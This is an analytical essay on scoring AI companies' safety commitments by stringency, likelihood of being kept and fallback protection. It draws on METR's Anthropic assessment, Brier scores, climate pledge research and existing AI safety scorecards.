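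Outsiders know more about the trigger than about what followed. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and let it interview staff. METR takes no payment for such work, though the companies provide access and free use of their models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and forecasts for a future model. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

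The threshold falls somewhere in the middle of that range, and people read the same evidence differently. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated from the private version of that report that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read METR's November report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had crossed it. The date matters to a grader because safeguards that are on time for a November trigger could be four months late for a July one. Anthropic has also conceded, in a filing that Zinner quotes, that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.

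METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that there were redactions. Readers of the public version can therefore decide whether to trust METR's judgement, but they can't repeat the assessment themselves.

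There is less evidence on whether Anthropic has carried out the plan. METR set out to measure the acceleration and review Anthropic's analysis of the risk, not to check that a logging system covers every critical process. The clearest evidence of progress is on finding ways round the safeguards, though it comes from Anthropic's account of a test it ran itself. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system for this and completed the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing the system with its bug bounties on biological weapons safeguards between April and September. That was a month before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

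Better evidence may be coming. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting evaluators with employee-like access inside the company, and by November it had begun working with some. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, so that they can verify safety practices and report incidents. This would bring outsiders much closer to the logs and the security work, but it is unclear how much they could publish, given what happened to METR's evidence.

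Anthropic's openness has been uneven. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September the company declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. A grader who only counts promises would also score a report published on time as a promise kept, even if the report was weak. For example, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and thought that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample.

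In early December 2026, then, a careful grader would mark one part of the plan as done, based on the company's evidence, and leave the rest open. The policy's one useful deadline is for the next risk report, which is due by the end of February 2027 because the last came out in August and the policy allows at most six months between reports.

### Checking the forecasts

An estimate of p is a forecast, so graders can be judged on its accuracy. For each commitment, a grader would publish a probability in advance, along with the trigger, the deadline and the person or body who decides whether the developer kept its word. The statement being forecast has to be specific, such as "By 28 February 2027 Anthropic will publish a risk report, and an outside reviewer will publish comments on it within 60 days." A statement like "Anthropic will take security seriously" is too vague to judge. If the trigger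 never occurs, the forecast is void and doesn't count for or against the grader.

The Brier score is a standard way to grade such forecasts. A kept commitment counts as 1 and a broken one as 0, and the score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

If ten commitments came due and developers kept six, a grader who gave all ten a 90% chance scores 0.33. That is worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time, because each of the four broken commitments adds a squared error of 0.81 before averaging. A grader who gave all ten 60%, the correct overall rate, scores 0.24, barely better than 0.25. A third grader, who gave 80% to the six that developers kept and 30% to the four they broke, scores 0.06. So the score rewards a grader for telling reliable commitments from unreliable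 ones as well as for getting the average right.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. If the true chance is p and the grader forecasts f, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is lowest, and therefore best, when f equals p. A grader who raises a forecast to please a company, or lowers it to look tough, can expect a worse score.

It takes many commitments to tell a good grader from a bad one. Suppose developers keep 70% of the promises that come due, and one grader always forecasts 70% while another always forecasts 90%. With five commitments, the overconfident grader gets an equal or better Brier score 53% of the time. With 50 commitments, that falls to about 8%. If-then commitments rarely come due, so a scorecard would need to pool forecasts across companies and include smaller promises with dates before its Brier score meant much.

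Anthropic has come close to publishing a forecast of this kind about itself. In February 2026 it set the goal of outperforming its bug bounty participants by 1 January 2027, and wrote that it had "moderate confidence" of success. It reported success almost three months early. Because Anthropic gave its confidence in words, the forecast's Brier score depends on what "moderate" meant. The score is 0.16 if it meant 60% and 0.04 if it meant 80%. The company's prediction about future acceleration, which was behind the November announcement, is even harder to score, because the filing did not specify which models it meant, how much faster it expected progress to be, or by when.

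Anthropic moves goals from its roadmap to a public archive when it has completed or "meaningfully modified" them. A scorer has to decide beforehand whether a modified goal counts as missed.

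## How does expected-value scoring work, and where does the arithmetic mislead?

Expected-value scoring weights each promise by the grader's estimate of how likely the developer is to keep it, so a promise counts for less when the developer is less likely to keep it. Two graders who agree on how protective each promise is and how likely each developer is to keep it can still rank the companies in opposite orders if they disagree about what happens after a developer breaks a promise.

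### Averaging the two outcomes

Once the trigger occurs, there are two possible outcomes. With probability p the developer keeps its commitment and the public gets the full protection, S. With probability 1 − p the developer breaks it and the public gets only the fallback, F. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives:

expected protection = pS + (1 − p)F

Suppose developer A makes a strict promise that it will probably break, so S is 90 and p is 0.35. Developer B makes a modest promise that it will probably keep, so S is 50 and p is 0.7. If either breaks its promise, its ordinary safeguards still provide 20 points of protection, so F is 20 for both. Among 100 developers exactly like A that have reached the trigger, about 35 keep the promise and provide 90 points each, while the other 65 break it and provide 20 each. The average is (35 × 90 + 65 × 20) / 100 = 44.5. For B, the same calculation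 gives 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 20 = 41.

A grader who reads only the written promises puts A far ahead, by 90 to 50. A grader who only multiplies S by p puts B ahead, by 35 to 31.5. The full formula puts A ahead again, by 44.5 to 41.

The plain product reverses the order because it treats a broken promise as worth nothing. It leaves out 13 points of fallback protection for A and 6 for B, because A is more likely to break its promise. The full formula can be rearranged as F + p(S − F). The public gets the fallback F in any case, and the promise adds the gap between S and F, multiplied by p. A's promise adds 0.35 × 70, or 24.5 points, and B's adds 0.7 × 30, or 21.

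Let p be the chance that A is kept. Under the product, A and B tie when 90p = 35, which happens when p is about 0.39. Under the full formula, they tie when 20 + 70p = 41, which happens when p is 0.30. The grader's estimate of 0.35 lies between the two, so the product ranks B higher and the full formula ranks A higher. Both methods would rank B higher if p were below 0.30, and A higher if p were above 0.39.

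The result also depends on the fallback. When both developers have the same fallback, B leads if it is below 10 points, A leads if it is above 10, and both score 38 if it is exactly 10. But there is no reason to expect the two fallbacks to match. A developer that planned to stop training might never have built good filters, and so have a low fallback. If A's fallback is 10 and B's is still 20, A scores 38 and B scores 41. A would need a fallback of more than about 14.6 to lead. Each point of fallback adds 0.65 points to A's score and only 0.3 to B's, so graders most need to know the fallback of the developers they trust least. They will rarely find it in a framework, because a company has little reason to publish a plan for breaking its own promises.

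The formula has two outcomes, but a company can do part of what it promised, so F has to be an average over all the ways of falling short. Suppose A has a 35% chance of stopping all training as promised, a 25% chance of continuing to train but keeping the model from the public (worth 60 points), and a 40% chance of doing nothing beyond its ordinary safeguards. Its score is then 31.5 + 15 + 8, or 54.5, which is ten points higher than before, although A is no more likely to keep its promise. The middle case is realistic. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, but that spring it still kept Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws, from general release. The Future of Life Institute notes that the public got a safeguarded successor in June.

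A high score can accompany a high risk, because p is conditional on the trigger occurring. Suppose A has an 80% chance of building the dangerous model this year, B has a 20% chance, and the points measure the share of harm prevented. If the trigger occurs, A leaves 55.5 points of harm unprevented and B leaves 59. Multiplying by the chance of the trigger gives an expected harm of 44.4 points for A and 11.8 for B, so A poses nearly four times the risk despite its better score.

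### The formula in a footnote

Among AI scorecards, the one proposal to multiply is in a footnote to the rubric by Alaga and colleagues. They advise against giving a framework a single overall grade, partly because their criteria are unlikely to matter equally. A framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else, they point out, would not deserve praise. But they expect some readers to average the grades in their heads anyway, so they think it might be important to work out an overall grade properly. As a possible formula, they give:

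(weight 1 × effectiveness) × (weight 2 × adherence) × (weight 3 × assurance)

They offer this as an example for graders who want to emphasise some categories and discourage low scores in any of them, but do not work it through or apply it to a company.

Multiplying the first two categories makes sense because the rubric defines effectiveness as how far the framework would keep risks acceptable "if adhered to", and adherence as whether the company will adhere to it. The chance that two things both happen is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. If a company has a 50% chance of following its framework, and the framework has an 80% chance of working if followed, the chance of both is 40%. Averaging the two numbers gives 65%, which is higher than the chance that the company follows the framework at all.

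The footnote leaves out the fallback, which is the chance that risks stay acceptable even if the company ignores its framework, because the model turns out to be harmless or other safeguards are enough. If that chance is 30%, it adds 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 percentage points, for a total of 55%. This calculation uses the full formula, with probabilities of staying safe in place of points of protection.

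The weights in the footnote have no effect on rankings because the categories are multiplied together, so the weights scale every company's score by the same factor. If a grader doubles the weight on effectiveness, A's score rises from 31.5 to 63 and B's from 35 to 70, and B still leads. Weights would matter if the categories were added, because they would then change how much one category counts against another.

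Exponents do change rankings. With S written as a fraction, squaring it gives A a score of 0.9² × 0.35, or 0.28, and B a score of 0.5² × 0.7, or 0.18, so A takes the lead. Raising S to the power of 1.18 produces a tie. But the result is no longer an expected value. A grader who squares S is claiming that 90 points of protection are worth more than three times as much as 50. That may be true, but then the grader should change the scale for S and defend the change openly.

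Assurance should not be multiplied into the score. Alaga and colleagues define it as whether third parties can provide assurance about the other two, so it describes how good the evidence is. Suppose outsiders can verify very little about A, and a grader scores its assurance at 0.5. Multiplying A's 44.5 by 0.5 gives about 22, barely more than the 20 points A would provide if it were certain to break its promise, even though the grader has learned nothing bad about A. Audits can make a company more likely to keep its word, but p already includes that effect, so a third factor would count it twice.

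Assurance is better used to set how wide a range the grader reports. If outsiders have good access to A, the grader might be confident that p is between 0.30 and 0.40, which gives a score between 41 and 48. With little access, p might be between 0.10 and 0.60, which gives a score between 27 and 62. Both score ranges have a midpoint of 44.5.

Some graders will still want to penalise companies for secrecy, since companies choose how much to disclose. They can do this openly by ranking companies on the lowest score in each one's range. Mushkani, in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), takes a similar approach in the AI Pluralism Index, which grades how far the people affected by AI can influence the organisations that build it. Where evidence is missing, he calculates the score with no credit for the missing items, with those items left out, and with full credit. He publishes all three scores and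 recommends the lowest for buyers and safety-critical uses.

### Product, mean and minimum

Graders can combine the two scores in other ways. The table below applies five methods to A and B. The mean and the minimum use p as a percentage.

| Method | A (S = 90, p = 0.35) | B (S = 50, p = 0.7) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stringency alone | 90 | 50 | A |
| Plain product, pS | 31.5 | 35 | B |
| Full formula with F = 20 | 44.5 | 41 | A |
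| Arithmetic mean of S and p | 62.5 | 60 | A |
| Minimum of S and p | 35 | 50 | B |

The mean agrees with the full formula here only by luck. It gives 50 both to a perfect promise that the developer is certain to break and to a promise to do nothing that the developer is certain to keep. The full formula gives the broken promise 20, the fallback value. In slides on building composite indices, the JRC (the European Commission's Joint Research Centre) explains that an arithmetic mean allows perfect substitution, so strength on one indicator can fully make up for weakness on another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, allows only partial substitution and penalises uneven scores. It ranks companies in the same order as the product of their scores.

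The JRC also warns that weights in such formulas represent trade-offs, not importance. In an equally weighted mean, ten points of S always count the same as ten points of p. In the full formula, the trade-off depends on the developer. Raising p by ten points adds 7 to A's score and 3 to B's, while raising S by ten adds 3.5 to A's and 7 to B's. This seems right, because extra reliability matters more when the promise is strong, and a stronger promise matters more when the developer is reliable.

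Taking the lower of the two scores rewards balance, but it compares 50 points of protection with a 70% chance as if they were on the same scale. It also ignores the higher score, so A could weaken its promise from 90 to 36 and still score 35. A minimum works better as a floor than as a way of ranking. Mushkani averages four equally weighted groups of indicators for the overall score, but recommends that buyers also set a minimum for each group so that a good average cannot hide a very poor score in one of them.

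### Letter grades, rare disasters and shaky estimates

Letter grades have an order, but the distances between them are not fixed, so the same grades can produce different rankings depending on the numbers assigned to them. Suppose framework X gets an A for effectiveness and a D for adherence, and framework Y gets a C for both. On the American grade-point scale, which the Future of Life Institute uses, an A is 4, a C is 2 and a D is 1, so both products are 4 and the frameworks tie. If the letters stand for typical school marks of 95%, 75% and 65%, X wins by 0.62 to 0.56. If a D means a 10% chance of compliance and a C means 50% on both measures, Y wins by 0.25 to about 0.10.

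Multiplying grades misleads even more when one of them is zero. The institute's July 2026 index graded nine companies in six areas, and six companies got an F for existential safety, which covers their preparation for extreme risks from future AI. An F is worth zero points, so multiplying each company's grades would give all six a total of zero, including Meta, which came fourth overall. The index's grades shouldn't be multiplied, because the six areas aren't steps in a probability calculation. But the footnote formula would also give zero to any company with a single F if an F counted as zero.

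The remedy is to ask graders from the start to score S and F in points of protection and p as a percentage that later events can test. If only letters are available, a grader can still rank one framework above another when it is at least as good in both categories and better in one, because that ranking holds whatever numbers the letters stand for. The letters alone do not show whether X or Y ranks higher.

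Another objection is that an average can hide the risk of catastrophe. The formula gives company A, with a 35% chance of 90 points and a 65% chance of 20, the same score as a guaranteed 44.5. But protection of 20 might let through a catastrophe that 50 would have prevented. Suppose 90 points of protection leaves a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, 50 leaves 1%, and 20 leaves 5%. A's overall chance is then 0.35 × 0.1% + 0.65 × 5%, or 3.3%. Company B, with a 70% chance of 50 points and a 30% chance of 20, has a 2.2% chance. B is safer, although A has the higher score.

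This fault is in the scale, and it can be fixed without changing the formula. A grader can average the chances of catastrophe directly, as in that example, or define points of protection so that each one prevents the same amount of expected harm. Nobody has reliable figures for how much each safeguard reduces the chance of catastrophe, and the ones used here are invented. Until someone does, a scorecard could print the chance of a breach next to the average (65% for A and 30% for B). B's relative advantage in keeping its word grows if the trigger occurs repeatedly. If it occurs three times and the outcomes are independent, B has a 34% chance of keeping its word every time and A has a 4% chance.

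A breach can also leave the public worse off than if the developer had promised nothing. Alaga and colleagues warn that a weakly supported framework can create a false sense of security, and a strict promise that the developer breaks could do the same. For example, a government that believed A might have put off passing a law. The grader can account for this by lowering A's fallback, and a modest cut can change the ranking. With a fallback of 5 instead of 20, A scores 34.75, well behind B.

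The most practical problem is that small errors in p can change the ranking. A leads by 3.5 points, and lowering its p from 0.35 to 0.30 eliminates the lead. Estimates of p are much less precise than that. For a developer that has kept three out of four promises, the standard deviation is about 0.18. An error that large changes A's score by 12.6 points and B's by 5.4. If both estimates are this uncertain and their errors are independent, the chance that A is ahead is only about 60%. If each developer had a record of 40 promises and the standard deviation were 0.07, the chance would still be only about 74%.

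Errors in S also matter, especially for reliable developers. SaferAI gave Meta 23% for risk identification, while the Future of Life Institute gave it 33% on nearly the same criteria. A ten-point error in S would move B's score by 7 points and A's by 3.5.

A scorecard can handle these problems by reporting the probability that one company is ahead of another, and calling it a tie when that probability is close to even. Some comparisons would still have a clear leader. For example, a third developer with S = 30, p = 0.5 and the same fallback scores 25, and A stays ahead of it unless A's p is below 0.07. Expected-value scoring is good at separating companies whose scores are far apart, but it isn't precise enough to rank twelve companies from first to last.

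### Three ways to feed the formula bad numbers

Scorecards usually average a company's marks, but averaging S and p separately across commitments before combining them can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose a company makes one strict promise with S = 90 and p = 0.2 and one lax promise with S = 30 and p = 0.9, with F = 20 for both. The promises score 34 and 29, an average of 31.5. But the average S is 60 and the average p is 0.55, which gives 42 in the formula. This error inflates the scores of companies that keep their easy promises and break their hard ones, which is probably the usual pattern. So the grader has to apply the formula to each commitment and then average the results. That isn't possible with a single grade for effectiveness and another for adherence, as in the footnote.

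Discretionary language can lead a grader to apply the same discount twice. SaferAI scores "we may" lower than "we will", which is reasonable when the text is the only evidence. Suppose a company writes that it may shut down a dangerous model, a step that would score 90 points, and a grader thinks there is a 20% chance that it will. With a fallback of 20, the expected protection is 34. A grader who also cuts S to 45 because of the word "may" gets 25. The grader can treat "may" as making a shutdown less likely or as a commitment to less than a shutdown, but not both. If the clause commits the company to nothing, the company cannot break it, and p has no meaning. It is simpler to base S on the action the clause describes and reflect the doubt only in p.

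The developer may also drop the promise before the trigger occurs. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. That is a share of changes, not of commitments, so a grader cannot use it as a probability. But because promises can be removed, p is the chance that the promise is still in force at the trigger multiplied by the chance that the developer then keeps it. If each is about 59%, p is 0.35. A grader who estimates only the second chance would use 0.59 and give A a score of 61 instead of 44.5.

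### No published scorecard applies the discount

No published scorecard of AI companies multiplies the strength of a promise by the chance that the company will keep it. Stelling and colleagues add up weighted marks for the written text, which amounts to setting p at 1 for every company. Mushkani gives no credit for principles without mechanisms, or for commitments to inclusion without published evidence or changes, which amounts to setting p at 0. The full formula gives S when p = 1 and F when p = 0, and a score between them for any other value of p.

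The Future of Life Institute lets seven expert reviewers weigh the indicators in each area as they like, averages their grades for each area, and then averages the area grades. A reviewer may well mark down a company that seems likely to break its promises, but the published grade does not show by how much, and nobody else can repeat the calculation.

AI Lab Watch comes a little closer to discounting for unreliability. Stein-Perlman weights each criterion by how important it is for safety and how much it reveals about a company's real safety. But the weights are the same for every company, and such a discount has to differ between companies. Stein-Perlman says the scores and weights are largely judgement calls and endorses the words on the site more than the numbers. *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which announced the site's new version, recommends the numbers just as weakly,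 and a reader asks there why the site has so many.

Multiplying SaferAI's scores for text by the White House study's scores for conduct produces a ranking that means almost nothing. Anthropic's scores are 34% and 80%, which gives 27.2, and OpenAI's are 33% and 83.3%, which gives 27.5. This would move OpenAI ahead of Anthropic at the top, but the difference is smaller than the rounding in SaferAI's scores. The White House promises were also different from the ones in the frameworks, and the scores for keeping them are not probabilities. The calculation also assumes a fallback of zero, meaning that a broken commitment provides no protection.

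### What climate researchers did

Climate researchers need to know how far to believe governments' promises to cut emissions, so they have gone further than anyone grading AI companies in rating how credible promises are. *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk* (Rogelj, Fransen and colleagues, 2023) rates confidence in each country's net-zero target as higher, lower or much lower, based on whether the target is legally binding, whether there is a credible plan for meeting it, and whether current policies would already reduce emissions over the next decade. The European Union met all three criteria and got the higher rating. About 90% of targets were rated lower or much lower. Insurance Journal's *Most Nations Aiming for Net-Zero Fail to Meet Targets, Study Shows* (2023) reports that the study covered about three dozen countries and rated China and the United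 States, the two largest emitters, "lower".

Rogelj and colleagues then modelled the warming that would follow if governments kept different sets of promises. Current policies alone led to a best estimate of 2.6°C by 2100. Adding the higher-confidence net-zero targets reduced it to 2.4°C, adding the lower-confidence ones to 2.0°C, and adding the rest to 1.9°C. If countries also kept all their pledges for 2030, warming would peak at about 1.7°C. So the higher-confidence targets accounted for only 0.2 of the 0.7 degrees of warming that the net-zero targets could prevent. With only the higher-confidence targets, there was a one in ten chance of 3.2°C.

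Current policies are the fallback in the formula, and Rogelj and colleagues estimated their effect instead of assuming it was zero. Each scenario counts a whole group of targets as either kept or not kept, without multiplying by probabilities. Made-up chances of 80%, 40% and 10% for the three groups would give about 0.33°C of expected avoided warming and leave warming of about 2.3°C, but the researchers had good reason not to invent such numbers. They also did not treat a low rating as a reason to drop a target. They argue that targets naturally come before the policies to meet them, and that a target a country is sure to reach adds no ambition.

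In another study, conducted between September 2020 and January 2021, 829 climate negotiators and scientists from more than 150 countries rated their own country's pledge under the Paris Agreement. They used separate five-point scales for how ambitious the pledge was, given the country's economic strength, and how confident they were that the country would honour it. Countries with more ambitious pledges also tended to have more credible ones, and Europe did especially well on both. The quality of a country's government explained more of the difference in credibility than anything else the researchers tested. But when they replaced the experts' ratings of ambition with an outside measure of what each country would have to do to keep warming to 1.5°C, more ambitious pledges were less credible. In *Strategic objectives underpin national climate pledges*, a later study based on interviews, policymakers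 and experts likewise said that wanting to be credible limited ambition.

The discount matters less if the developers with the strictest promises are also the most reliable. Ranking them on the text then gives roughly the same order as ranking them on expected value, so estimating p is unnecessary for the ranking. The example of A and B assumes that the stricter developer is less reliable. The little evidence about AI companies is hard to separate from how much they publish. OpenAI and Anthropic have the top two scores for their frameworks and also came first and second in the White House study, but both scorecards give higher scores to companies that put a lot in writing.

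The climate tests would translate fairly well. A grader could ask whether a law such as California's SB 53 binds the developer to the commitment, whether the developer has the staff and the plan to carry it out, and whether it is already doing some of the work. The rest of the comparison is weaker:

- Researchers can estimate a country's emissions every year, so a government that is off course will show it decades before its deadline. An if-then commitment may give no sign until the trigger occurs.
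- Climate models convert tonnes of carbon dioxide into degrees of warming, with a known range of error. Nobody has a model that converts a developer's safeguards into harm prevented, so the scale for S and F rests on judgement.
- One country's failure usually adds a fraction of a degree. One developer's failure could be enough for a catastrophe, so an average across companies can hide more than an average across countries.

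Climate researchers have better data but have not agreed on a method. *Global implications of uncertainty in China's climate policy delivery*, which assesses how likely China is to meet its targets in each sector, notes that studies define policy credibility differently and have no standard way to assess it.

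## What is gained by reporting two scores instead of one?

A grader who distrusts the formula for combining a commitment's stringency with its probability of being kept can publish the two scores separately and let readers weigh them. No group that grades AI companies publishes exactly this pair. The Centre for the Governance of AI's rubric has the clearest design for it, and the Future of Life Institute gathers much of the necessary evidence but averages it into a single grade.

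### A rubric with no total

Alaga and colleagues sort their criteria into effectiveness, adherence and assurance, which they multiply together in a footnote. The grader considers 21 indicators and gives each of the seven criteria a letter grade.

| Category | Criterion | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | "Credibility" | Clear causal pathways from the framework to lower risk; empirical evidence for them; agreement among experts |
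| | Robustness | Safety margins; overlapping safeguards; stress tests; regular updates |
| Adherence | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment | Nine indicators on matters such as staff, money, incentives and oversight |
| Assurance | Transparency | Clear wording; complete descriptions; reasons for each commitment |
| | External scrutiny | Independent expert review; audits of how the company carries out the framework |

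Effectiveness is close to stringency, and adherence is close to probability of fulfilment. Alaga and colleagues intend effectiveness as an absolute standard, so matching the industry's best practice does not guarantee a good grade. They suggest that the ideal framework might lean towards not training frontier models until someone can formally verify that they are safe. A company with that policy would do badly on most of SaferAI's checklist, which rewards full descriptions of risk management.

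The letters run from A to F, including E. Each one combines judgements of how far the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the effort matches the stakes. A C means that the framework satisfies the core of the criterion, has notable weaknesses and reflects an effort just short of what the stakes call for. The definitions don't settle which letter to give when these judgements conflict, as they would if a company worked very hard on a problem that nobody knows how to solve and still left most of it undone.

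Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply the rubric. A survey needs the fewest resources. Experts, preferably more than 20 and independent, grade each criterion and can give their reasons. The organisers report the average grades and can also report how much they varied. In a Delphi study, the experts grade the framework, read anonymous summaries of one another's reasons, discuss them in a workshop and then revise their grades. The discussion can expose them to new arguments, but they may drift towards the views of the most prominent expert. In an audit, the graders see confidential information and can interview staff. Audits take the most time and depend on the company's cooperation.

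Alaga and colleagues think audits are especially useful for four of the seven criteria, including all three under adherence. Anyone can read a framework, but usually only someone inside the company can find out whether the safety team can get the money and computing power it needs. A scorecard based on public documents will therefore have better evidence about what a company promises than about how likely it is to keep those promises. Separate scores make it possible to report a wider range of uncertainty for adherence.

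"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" recommends giving a separate grade for each of its seven criteria. Grading the 21 indicators would often take too long, and giving only one grade, or even three, would lose important detail. But the paper acknowledges that readers may average the letter grades anyway.

Their own example shows how badly that average can mislead. They grade five imaginary frameworks but do not add up the grades. The table below adds them up, counting an A as 5 and an F as 0. This assumes equal gaps between letters, which is crude but probably what most readers would assume.

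| Framework | Effectiveness | Adherence | Assurance | Average of all seven criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

Framework 2 ranks second overall because outsiders scrutinise it closely, yet it has the lowest adherence score of the five, with an F for compliance. Framework 4 ranks last, although its company is more likely to follow it than the companies behind frameworks 1, 2 and 3 are to follow theirs. A reader given separate grades for effectiveness and adherence would see both facts.

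Separate grades do not remove the rubric's other limitations. Graders need expertise in AI safety that few people have, the list of criteria is probably incomplete, and a company can learn from a poor grade what to improve but not how to improve it.

### What the AI Safety Index separates and then merges

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute sorted 37 indicators into six domains. Its staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the nine companies a survey, which five answered. Outside experts then graded the domains in their own fields against absolute standards. The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores.

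Because the domains are weighted equally but contain different numbers of indicators, some indicators count more than others. The information sharing domain has ten indicators and the safety frameworks domain has four, so an indicator about frameworks counts on average two and a half times as much as one about information sharing.

Two of the domains nearly separate promises from conduct. The safety frameworks domain covers what companies have published about managing severe risks, which the institute's own graders assess using SaferAI's four groups of criteria. The risk assessment domain covers the tests that companies and outsiders have run on the companies' flagship models. It focuses on "implemented assessments, not stated commitments".

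| Company | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | 2.01 |
| Meta | C- | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | F | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | D- | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | 0.33 |

xAI has better grades than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese developers, in both of these domains, but it has a lower overall score than either. The main reason is an F for current harms, where the other two got a C-. One expert cited reports that people had used xAI's model to make sexual images of minors. That is a good reason to mark a company down, but it has little to do with whether the company will keep a promise about catastrophic risk. Someone who used the overall score to judge xAI's safety commitments against Z.ai's would get the order wrong.

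The overall score also hides the fact that the top two companies lead in different areas. Anthropic leads in five domains, but the institute ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because OpenAI runs a broader set of tests and works with a wider range of outside testers. Both companies have the same letter grade there, probably because the index rounds down. Anthropic's overall 2.66, for example, appears as a C+, which starts at 2.3, although it is much closer to a B-, which starts at 2.7. Anthropic has the better framework and OpenAI the better testing, but the overall score shows only that Anthropic is 0.38 points ahead.

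For most pairs of companies, though, the second grade doesn't change which one ranks higher. In 27 of the 36 possible pairs among the nine companies, one company has the higher letter in both domains. In the other nine, the two companies tie in at least one domain, so the two grades never rank a pair in opposite orders. If promises and conduct always went together like this, one score would rank companies nearly as well as two. But the agreement may partly reflect how the institute grades. Its evidence is mostly public, so a company that publishes a lot has an advantage in both domains, and the institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice.

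Neither domain measures only one quality, either. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework, but both got a D- for safety frameworks. The institute attributes this partly to the companies having signed commitments and partly to their dedicated safety teams. A safety team is evidence that a company might carry out a promise, so it belongs under probability of fulfilment. Some experts also considered whether companies would stand by their frameworks when grading them, since several developers had weakened their pledges to pause.

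Risk assessment measures how good a company's testing is, not whether the company did what it promised. No company ran a human uplift trial, an experiment on how far a model increases people's ability to cause harm, for the flagship models in the index. The experts could fault all nine companies for this, whether or not a company had promised such a trial. The indicator that comes closest to measuring fulfilment tracks whether companies have kept the commitments they made in Seoul. It is one of ten under information sharing, and would make up less than 2% of the overall score if every indicator in that domain counted equally.

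A single domain grade sometimes covers both promises and conduct. Meta got a D+ for governance. The experts thought its whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but they marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Readers have to find this in the commentary, because a company that faithfully followed a mediocre policy could get the same grade.

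### Credit for a plan

Stein-Perlman started AI Lab Watch in April 2024, working alone and without funding. It listed actions that would make AI development safer and rated companies on whether they were taking them. According to the Future of Life Institute, AI Lab Watch had its last major update on 15 September 2025, so its scores describe older models and policies than the current ones.

The site's separate list of commitments showed what each company had promised but did not score how much the promises were worth or how likely the company was to keep them. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies commitments*, the post that introduced the list, argues that announcing a good action makes a company more likely to take it and can get the company credit. It also advises companies to distinguish their plans for various situations from binding commitments.

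The scorecard could not avoid promises entirely. When AI Lab Watch's launch was discussed on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected to the criteria for releasing models, which gave points for specific countermeasures such as checking customers' identities. The commenter thought current models posed too little risk to justify some of these, and that companies should get the points if they had a plan to act when models became powerful and if "their implementation of the plan is credible".

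Stein-Perlman agreed that the criteria were flawed, though changing them would probably not have altered any company's score at the time. Better criteria would give points to a company that already checked identities, or that had shown it was ready to start at a threshold that wasn't too high. But Stein-Perlman also saw a problem "if you can get the points by just saying you'll do something". For the security of model weights, only actual security should count, because no demonstration that a company could achieve it would be fully convincing. The closest would be a server that well-funded professional testers had failed to break into, and even that would cover only part of the problem.

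Reporting two scores makes it much easier to grade a good plan that a company has barely begun to prepare for. The plan gets high marks for stringency and low marks for probability of fulfilment. With one score, the grader must give it full points despite how little the company has prepared, no points even though it is sensible, or partial points that readers can't interpret. Two scores show readers where the grader judged the plan's credibility, though they don't make that judgement any easier.

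Another commenter in the same discussion had two complaints that would be hard to address with a single score. The commenter thought Microsoft's 1% for risk assessment seemed wrong, reasoning that Microsoft must be checking for the relevant hazards because it had signed the White House commitments. But the commenter also thought the scorecard gave far too many points for voluntary commitments, since companies can easily break them. A scorecard with two columns could have recorded Microsoft's promise in one and any doubts about it in the other.

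OpenAI's pledge to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, attracted both kinds of criticism. When AI Lab Watch launched on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter complained that the scores ignored OpenAI's commitment of 20% of its computing power to the team. Stein-Perlman questioned the pledge's stringency, replying that it covered only 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, and that this might be quite little by 2027. On LessWrong, someone raised the question of fulfilment, asking whether OpenAI's score for alignment research should fall to zero now that the team no longer existed. Either argument would lower a single score, and readers couldn't tell from the lower number which one the grader had accepted.

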